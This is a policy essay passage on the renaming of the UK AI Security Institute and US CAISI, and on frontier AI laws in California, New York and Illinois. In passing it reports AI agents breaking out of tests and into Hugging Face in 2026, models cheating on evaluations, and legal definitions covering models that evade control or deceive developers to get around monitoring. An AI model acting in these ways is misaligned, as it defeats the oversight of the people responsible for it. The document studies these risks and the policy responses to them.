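Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. He explained the change to Parliament on 24 February in a written statement and a letter, which differ slightly.

In the statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". On this account, only the name changed. In the letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which sounds more like an instruction about the future. He added that the change matched what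 the public expected of such a body.

Hogarth insisted that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". A spokesperson for Kyle's department went further and told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities". Hogarth's claim has some support, since the advisory board of the earlier taskforce included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

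But AISI had worked on more than security. Meyer points out that it had explicitly addressed the manipulation of public opinion and the risk that AI in transport or emergency services could reinforce social biases. It had also invited grant applications on these topics. Sunak, too, had mentioned bias first when he described AISI's remit.

Hogarth was talking about the institute's emphasis while his critics were talking about its scope, so both could be right. A subject can be within an institute's remit without being a priority, and ministers can then remove it. Measuring how much work the institute gave up would require a count of its staff and grants by subject before and after the announcement, which neither side offered.

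The mention of free speech is odd because AISI tested models and had no power over what anyone could say or publish. The closest subject in its remit was misinformation. Pairing "bias" with "freedom of speech" makes more sense as an answer to the American charge that safety was a cover for censorship. Meyer thought the new mission seemed to be part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump, and noted that Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The timing is consistent with his reading, but the reasons in Kyle's documents are different, chiefly national security and economic growth, and the documents don't show what he thought about Washington.

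Kyle's use of "security" in London in 2025 was also broader than the national-security sense. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Police usually handle the last two, and he set up a "criminal misuse" team to study such crimes with the Home Office. Harris had counted one of them, fraud against older people, as a safety issue in Washington in 2023.

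On the day of the announcement, Meyer wrote, wrongly as it turned out, that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok. Both of Kyle's documents cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Kyle told Parliament that the country must not ignore these risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

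### The objections about bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He also said it was unclear whether anyone else in government had a plan for these harms.

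Kyle answered ten days later. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce bias, and his department's work on AI assurance, or methods of checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither is much like a public laboratory that gets access to new frontier models and tests them, so something was lost, though how much depends on which biased systems cause the harm. In the best-known Australian and Dutch scandals, welfare agencies using automated systems wrongly pursued people for money, and AISI would have had little to do with those systems even under its 2023 remit.

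Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected for a different reason. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, called security and transparency "mutually reinforcing pillars", meaning that the government did not need to trade one for the other. He feared that if ministers ignored the data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about that data alone. The department replied that it remained committed to tackling bias through regulators and the market, which does not really address who gets to see the training data.

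### America chooses neither word

The American institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. In 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* that the Trump administration planned to rename it within days. According to one source who had seen a draft press release, the renamed body would have largely the same responsibilities. The institute had narrowly escaped major staff cuts earlier that year, and the administration had left it out of the Paris summit.

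In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name contains neither "safety" nor "security", although the work he described was mostly about security. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Readers might have expected his complaint to name safety instead of national security. He may have meant that the previous administration had stretched national security to cover other aims, but he gave no example.

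CAISI's tasks fell into roughly three groups:

- It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- It would assess foreign AI systems, including the possibility of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence".
- It would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help to secure American dominance of international standards.

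The first group continues the old institute's work, while the last is a trade policy that could apply just as well to other industries.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the new name signalled a move away from "safety", while the body's primary role looked "more or less the same". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its president, Brad Carson, described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with bipartisan support. Industry groups were also broadly positive, though CIO Dive noted concern about proposed budget cuts at NIST and the departure of key staff.

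### The work before and after

The table compares what each institute covered before and after its name changed. The early British entries are based on the AI Safety Institute's review of its first year, and the later ones on the AI Security Institute's list of research areas. "Not named" means the official list of tasks omits the subject, though some staff may still work on it.

| Subject | AISI before February 2025 | AISI since | US institute before June 2025 | CAISI and its successor |
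|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested, with published results | Tested | Named priority |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Named priority | Tested, mainly biology | Named priority |
| Loss of control | Studied whether models might resist human control | Research on control and autonomy | Tested a related ability, AI development | Not named, but NIST has published guidance on incidents in training |
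| Alignment research | Not among the three founding risk areas | Research area of its own | No prominent programme | Not named |
| Societal effects | Persuasion, misinformation, public services | Human influence and societal resilience | Within Harris's definition | Foreign influence only |
| Bias | In the remit, with calls for grant applications | Excluded | Within Harris's definition | Not named |

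In Britain, bias was the only topic dropped. The new institute studies how to oversee AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned" and whether they could copy themselves or evade control, which are among the oldest topics in the catastrophic-risk sense of AI safety. It also still studies society, though Meyer had reported that it would stop. Its list of topics includes the use of AI to influence people's views and reduce their autonomy. Someone who read the list without the institute's name would probably guess that it belonged to an AI safety institute.

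The comparison shows that an institute named for security can do alignment research if its leaders want it to. It doesn't show that the new name caused the growth in that research, because models became more capable over the same period and AISI's budget also matters.

The institute's mission statement has also changed. In 2024, its mission was to give governments an empirical understanding of "the safety" of advanced AI. As the AI Security Institute, its mission is now to give them a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". The new wording uses neither "safety" nor "security".

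The American comparison is harder because Harris's definition was always broader than the old institute's tests, so less was lost in practice than in language. CAISI has also gained work. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, tied to national security, which bring the number of companies with agreements to five. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the parties renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

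Testing for a kind of bias did return to the American work, with a different target. In 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Kyle's institute had just given up testing for slanted output, but in CAISI's evaluation such testing counted as protection against a foreign government.

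### Who kept "safety"

Several governments kept "safety" in their institutes' names. Singapore still has an AI Safety Institute and Canada an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and both have published blog posts on open questions in AI testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Slides from a May 2026 workshop show that the Japan AI Safety Institute also kept its original name, though much of what they discuss is security, such as protecting AI systems from cyberattacks and preparing for incidents. The AI Security Institute also does alignment work, so an institute's work evidently isn't limited to what its name suggests.

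France's body is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security in English. The French word *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security", so "security" may be the translator's choice rather than a sign that France preferred the British term.

The network these bodies belong to has also changed its name. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) brought together Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States to "advance AI safety". At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement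 and evaluations driven forward* called it a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

The network's new name describes its method but not its purpose. Only some members still had "safety" in their own names, so measurement may have been the only work they could all agree they did. The network's first guidance document fits the new name. It advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable, which is useful whether they are worried about chemical weapons or poor customer service.

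### From "AI" to "SI"

Little more than a year after CAISI got its name, Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". He had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the aim as improving the technology's image, at a time when 71% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails.

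The order covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, but does not change older regulations and contracts. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress and to assess whether it should replace the existing one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

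CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its tasks stayed the same. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word Lutnick's 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". It keeps the same three "demonstrable risks" and the opposition to foreign regulation. The page still uses the old name in a link to a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model.

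Elsewhere the order led to some awkward moments. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country. When a reporter asked whether AI might be involved, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, first corrected the term. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he said. Hendrix (2026), who reported the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking. A few days later, Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

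The change makes it harder for anyone worried about catastrophe to ask the government about it. As TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out, researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. That kind of AI was the subject of Yampolskiy's 2013 paper and of OpenAI's Superalignment team. American officials now use the word for systems that have existed for decades, including ones that help sort mail, so a federal agency asked what it is doing about the risks of superintelligence could truthfully answer by describing its work on fraud detection.

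The administration has meanwhile moved control of the testing closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science director and the national cyber director. Some press coverage still uses the older term, and CNA described CAISSI as a unit that evaluates models "for safety and capabilities".

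### Both words in London

British ministers kept saying "safety", and by late 2026 they were using the word more freely. When Jade Leung left her job as AISI's chief technology officer that September, the Cabinet Office praised her work on "AI safety and security" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which used that phrase or a close variant three times. In May, AISI, which is now part of the Cabinet Office, had announced a partnership with Microsoft to strengthen "frontier AI safety".

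On 12 October, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He called "the safety of the British public" a non-negotiable priority. He began with social harms, citing his ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a planned social media ban for under-16s. He then said AISI would play a significant role in shaping technical standards. He compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate, initially with four inspectors, because its child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

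His "safety" was broader than AISI's work. It covered children on social media and came close to the sense Harris had proposed three years earlier, while the institute kept its narrower job and newer name. This division of labour looks workable, because a minister can promise safety in general and give one part of it to a body that specialises in severe risks. Albergotti recommends roughly this with the comparison to workplace inspectors. However, Kyle had assigned bias to other programmes, and the social harms Narayan chose to mention were about sexual images and children.

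AISI has been compared to factory inspectors, but they could enforce the law, whereas AISI studies models and advises. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

### Whether the word "security" protects the work

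Supporters of the British change can argue that a security institute is hard to dismiss as woke. National security has backers in every large party, the intelligence agencies will share expertise with the institute, and a minister who wants to cut its budget has to justify reducing protection from biological weapons. The institute can then continue research on alignment and loss of control. AISI's record since 2025 is consistent with this argument.

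The American record fits this explanation less well than people sometimes assume. CAISI survived without "security" in its name, so the word cannot have saved it. Officials also drafted a version of the name that kept "Safety" and wrote a press release for it, which suggests that the word was unwelcome in Trump's Washington but would not have ended the institute. Japan, Singapore and Canada kept both the word and their institutes, though none of their governments was campaigning against the word. No institute has insisted on keeping "safety" under a hostile government, so the question remains unsettled.

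Those on the other side mainly worry that "security" directs attention to enemies and away from accidents. Kyle promised protection from people "who would look to use AI against our institutions", and every crime on his list is something a person does deliberately. An attacker might exploit any of the three American "demonstrable risks". If officials took Lin and colleagues' definition of security literally, they would study only intentional attacks and leave to others any disaster that a model caused by accident while helping someone.

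AISI has avoided this by ignoring the literal meaning of "security", since much of its research on control and alignment does not assume a human attacker. That approach depends on its current leaders. A future minister who wanted savings could cite the institute's name as a reason to stop funding mathematical research on alignment.

Lutnick's word "demonstrable" may matter more than "security". Read strictly, it excludes risks that nobody can yet show, and a demonstration of human extinction would come too late. A more generous reading would count a laboratory experiment in which a model escapes its sandbox. NIST's work seems compatible with that reading. CAISI's research blog discusses models that cheat on evaluations, a problem related to the reward hacking in "Concrete Problems". After AI agents broke out of several companies' tests in 2026, NIST also announced guidance on incident response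 during "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", but waiting for proof often means acting after the incidents, as NIST did here.

Neither institute now covers the man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, since that harm involves no adversary and is not a catastrophe. Harris's definition did include cases like his, but there is little sign that the old American institute would have worked on them.

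Another worry is secrecy. Aviation investigators publish their findings so that other airlines can avoid the same accident, while security agencies keep vulnerabilities secret so that attackers can't use them. This difference affected AI policy in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as largely about defending federal computers and critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. The order also created a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, agencies will write a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier, and the National Security Agency (NSA) will apply it.

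Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it or to stay just below the threshold, and prevents hostile states from using it as a list of abilities worth having. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible, or noticing if somebody moves it to suit a favoured company. CSIS thought that technology executives already had an "astonishing sway" over the executive branch, which makes such favouritism hard to dismiss.

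Some of this secrecy comes from the subject rather than the name. Any institute that tests whether a model can help make nerve gas has results it should not publish. The Canadian institute, which still has "Safety" in its title, argues for as much openness as possible about the purpose and methods of an evaluation, while withholding weapons data and the details of successful jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute follows a broadly similar practice and publishes reports on the cyber abilities of named models such as GPT-5.5. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models. Under the June order, by contrast, the NSA will tell developers and researchers "as appropriate" which models it has classified as frontier, and the NSA decides what is appropriate.

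## Effects on legislation

A word can matter in four parts of a law: the title, the definitions, the duties placed on companies, and exemptions that protect some laws from a general rule. Sponsors use the word in the title to win votes. If drafters define it, the definition determines which harms the law covers. "Safety" and "security" stand out most in titles, which have little legal force of their own.

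*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared California's Senate Bill 1047, then awaiting the governor's signature, with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Both were about safe AI, but the blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A model could therefore satisfy one and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to work on together without agreeing what it means. That looseness may help a bill gather supporters, but it doesn't help a judge, who will look at the definitions to decide whether a company broke the law.

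### One definition under three titles

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both have "safety" in their titles. The title of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains neither "safety" nor "security".

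In fact all three define the harm in the same words. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
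- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended RAISE, repeats this definition, and so does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

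Illinois also had a bill with quite different contents, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, whose title differed only in lacking the word "Measures". It would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping rules. A developer could also have met the bill's main safety requirement by accepting the European Union's rules or by signing an agreement with a federal agency.

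The definition of catastrophic risk would not cover the case of a girl who asks a chatbot how to hurt herself, because she is one person and encouraging suicide is not a listed act. Even if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, the definition probably would not apply, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. It would cover the case of a man with a pathogen if the model gave him expert-level help and the pathogen could seriously hurt more than 50 people, unless he could have found much the same information elsewhere. It would not cover the case of the man in Harris's speech who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

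For the agent that uses a stray password, the definition of a reportable incident matters more. Developers in all three states must report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights both count if they result in even one death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An incident in which an agent entered another firm's systems, injured nobody and hid nothing from its developer would probably not qualify.

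California has a separate law for something close to the girl's case. *California SB 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law's provisions use the word "safety" only once, in a reference to California's Health and Safety Code, although people would ordinarily call it a child-safety law, or an AI safety law in the content sense.

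### The texts compared

The table gives thresholds from the texts themselves. A count of "operations" measures the arithmetic a developer used to train a model.

| Law or code | Harm defined | Threshold | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Critical harm" from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or serious crimes by a lightly supervised model | Mass casualties; for attacks and crimes, $500 million in damage is enough | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Build in a way to shut the model down; take reasonable care; withhold it if the risk is unreasonable; annual audit |
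| California SB 53 (2025) | "Catastrophic risk", as defined above | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a risk framework and test summaries; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state |
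| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Suicide and self-harm content; sexual material for minors | None | Anyone who offers companion chatbots to Californians | Maintain a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
| EU code, safety and security chapter (2025) | "Systemic risk", including four named risks | No casualty figure; the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks until they are acceptable |

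The two California frontier bills differ most in the duties they place on developers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires them to publish and follow a method for assessing such risks, but largely lets them choose their own thresholds and precautions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies are large enough to have the full set of duties under SB 53.

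The European code is voluntary. According to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it gives companies a way to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits the chapter to models, not AI systems, so it does not cover the software a health insurer uses to decide claims.

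The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of a company policy based on the chapter and published by the testing organisation METR, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The agent with the stray password might meet that description before it hurt anyone, whereas the American laws set a threshold of deaths or large financial losses for nearly every version of the same danger.

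An act's title does not determine any of these definitions, and legislators changed several of them without changing the title, as they did with RAISE. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for developers that had spent $100 million on computing. The amended act uses California's figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's stated objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

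California's own figures were negotiated. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the threshold at 100 people and would have required developers to undergo audits from 2030. The later version lowered the threshold to 50 people, but dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In its later analysis, the committee attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns.

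The EU's drafters also changed their list of systemic risks, though "safety and security" would have been a reasonable heading for both the early and final versions. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the drafters "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk, and that early drafts listed infringements of fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final code puts risks to those rights in an appendix of broader risk types, apart from the four that need particular attention.

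### Where an undefined word has force

The word "safety" still has some influence in laws that define their terms, because legislators sometimes use it in the body of a law without defining it. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". Someone who has spent ten years working on content filters could claim that expertise, and so could someone who studies whether models resist being switched off. The state has to decide which of them can judge a company's plan for preventing a biological attack.

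New York's amended RAISE Act gives regulators more room to interpret "safety" broadly. It lets them consider extra reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", in line with the act's purpose. Because the act is about catastrophic risk, a court would probably read the phrase as limited to that. But an official who took "safety" to cover all harms would have some basis for asking about more than weapons and cyberattacks. SB 1047 would have left similar room for interpretation, since its definition of critical harm included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

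The label can also affect whether a bill passes. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that a politician could use the bill to punish speech. The *Guide to SB 1047*, posted on LessWrong, imagines a governor asking the attorney general to shut down Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, as a threat to democracy. The attorney general replies that the bill covers catastrophic harm, not mean posts. The guide argues that a court would be hard to persuade otherwise, because the bill refers to weapons, mass casualties and $500 million in damage. The opponents' fear is another form of the fear of "woke AI", and the answer to it depends on how the bill defines harm rather than on the label.

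### Whether child-safety laws displaced laws on catastrophe

A legislature has limited time, and its members may feel that they have dealt with AI safety once they have protected teenagers from chatbots. Bills about children could then pass while bills about catastrophic risks stall. Both kinds of bill could instead become more likely to pass if parents' groups and people worried about extinction supported each other's bills.

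California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That was a month before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death and four months before SB 243 was introduced, so crowding out does not explain the veto. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 picked out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

A year later, Governor Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI and a law on chatbots within two weeks of each other. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) dates the signing of SB 53, the frontier AI law, to 29 September, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) dates the signing of the chatbot law to 13 October. Neither bill kept the other from passing, at least in that session.

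It is harder to show that child protection helped. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists SB 53's supporters as a technology watchdog, the state's Little Hoover Commission, a large service workers' union and groups that fear rogue AI. The coalition is fairly broad for a bill with a narrow definition of harm, but the list includes no children's charity. In New York, the Senate passed RAISE almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The Raine family did not sue OpenAI until August, so their case cannot explain the vote, though Hochul may have considered it when she signed the act in December.

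A simpler explanation for SB 53's success is that companies had less reason to fight it and the governor had his own experts' backing. After the veto, Newsom ordered an expert report, which recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. The bill also contained no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models.

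The two California bills of 2025 also both lost their provisions for third-party audits. An early California Legislature analysis of SB 243 describes regular audits by an independent third party, which the final law does not contain. A later analysis notes that the bill had lost some of its support. The loss of audits from both bills suggests a shared cause rather than competition between child safety and catastrophic risk for legislators' attention, which might have strengthened one bill at the other's expense. The obvious candidate is resistance from companies that did not want auditors.

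An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705), defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk and put both in one published plan. It still defined the two risks separately. Catastrophic risk required more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, while the death or injury of one child was a reportable incident. The revenue threshold was $25 million for the chatbot duties and $500 million for frontier developers.

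HB 4705 was stricter about catastrophic risk than SB 315, the frontier law Illinois enacted. It would have banned any use or release of a frontier model that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk, much as SB 1047 would have. It would also have counted a loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Its sponsor may have expected child protection to attract votes for these provisions. SB 315 had backing from both parties without relying on child protection, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* labels it "Broadly Bipartisan".

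The AI agent incidents of 2026 did not cause SB 315 to pass either. The Illinois legislature passed the bill in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins). The best-known incident, in which AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, became public on 16 July.

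Three states that passed frontier laws are a poor sample for detecting displacement, however, because a frontier bill that lost out to chatbot legislation would have stalled in another state's committee. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* places SB 243 at the front of a wider movement, so frontier bills have many chatbot bills to compete with. A better test would count both kinds of bill in every state, including bills that died, and check whether the same sponsors and committees dropped one kind to work on the other.

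The laws differ in who can enforce them. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's act rules out private lawsuits, and only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's SB 315. This difference follows from the harms, since a family can identify the injured child and the conversation involved, while most violations of a frontier law, such as a missing report, have no identifiable victim.

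### The exemption for child safety

Congress could remove these differences by overriding (“preempting”) state AI laws. The wording of any exemption would then matter more than anything in the state laws.

In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The ban failed partly because of concerns about children. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a shorter pause with an exemption for child-safety laws, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal because she thought the wording would still leave children exposed. On 1 July the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had also objected, defending the states' right to make their own rules. The pause could have stopped states from enforcing laws like RAISE and SB 53, so an objection made largely on behalf of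 children also helped protect laws on frontier AI.

President Trump returned to the idea on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, as a summary of the White House order explains. An order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also wanted Congress to pass a national standard that would. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions* lists what the standard would leave to the states:

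- child safety protections;
- computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms;
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics, which officials would determine later.

SB 243 fits the first exemption at least in part, since some of its duties protect minors and others protect users of any age. SB 53 and RAISE fit none of the named exemptions. The best case for exempting them rests on the unspecified "other topics", or on the "measures to keep communities safe" that Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* lists among the aims of the national standard. A lawyer could argue that preventing a biological attack keeps communities safe, but the phrase is so vague that it could apply to almost anything.

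Federal officials specifically exempted laws on children's safety, so a law called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act gets no protection from the word "safety" in its title. Frontier laws are exposed because officials distinguish them from child safety laws, not because the meaning of "safety" has blurred. If officials had treated all "AI safety" laws as one kind of thing, the exemption might have protected both.

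Politics also helps explain why state frontier AI laws were exposed to federal preemption while child-protection laws were exempt. Frontier laws fall mainly on a handful of very rich companies, which would rather deal with one government than fifty, and the administration wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard. Protecting children is popular in both parties. A president who wanted to limit state regulation would probably have chosen the same exemption whatever researchers called their field.

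The narrow definition may even have given frontier laws some protection from the order, which directed officials to look for state laws that required ideological bias or altered truthful outputs. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that RAISE is unusual in targeting catastrophe. A broader RAISE Act, based on the all-harms sense of "AI safety", would have been an easier target.

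So far the order has not stopped states from acting. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after it was issued, on 19 December, and signed its amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026, when Levi and colleagues were still describing a growing patchwork of state laws. Federal pressure may have encouraged New York to copy California's definitions, because matching laws weaken the complaint about fifty different sets of rules. The timing is consistent with this, but Hochul gave a different reason, and California's law was already available as a template.

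All three states also let a federal standard replace state rules, under conditions each state sets. Under SB 53, a developer can satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that California has judged substantially equivalent or stricter. New York has a similar rule but also requires copies of the reports. Illinois adds that the federal standard must require independent audits. These clauses provide for a federal replacement, but they don't protect the state rules from a federal law that cancels them without putting anything in their place.

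According to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 315 reserves the regulation of AI exclusively to the state of Illinois, which prevents its cities from passing their own AI rules. Illinois fears that Congress will similarly preempt state laws.

### Loss of control in a cyber bill

Britain has no frontier-model law like those in the American states. The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in Parliament in November 2025. The bill is meant to protect essential services from cyberattack, but a government that classes AI as a "security" matter could also use it to regulate AI.

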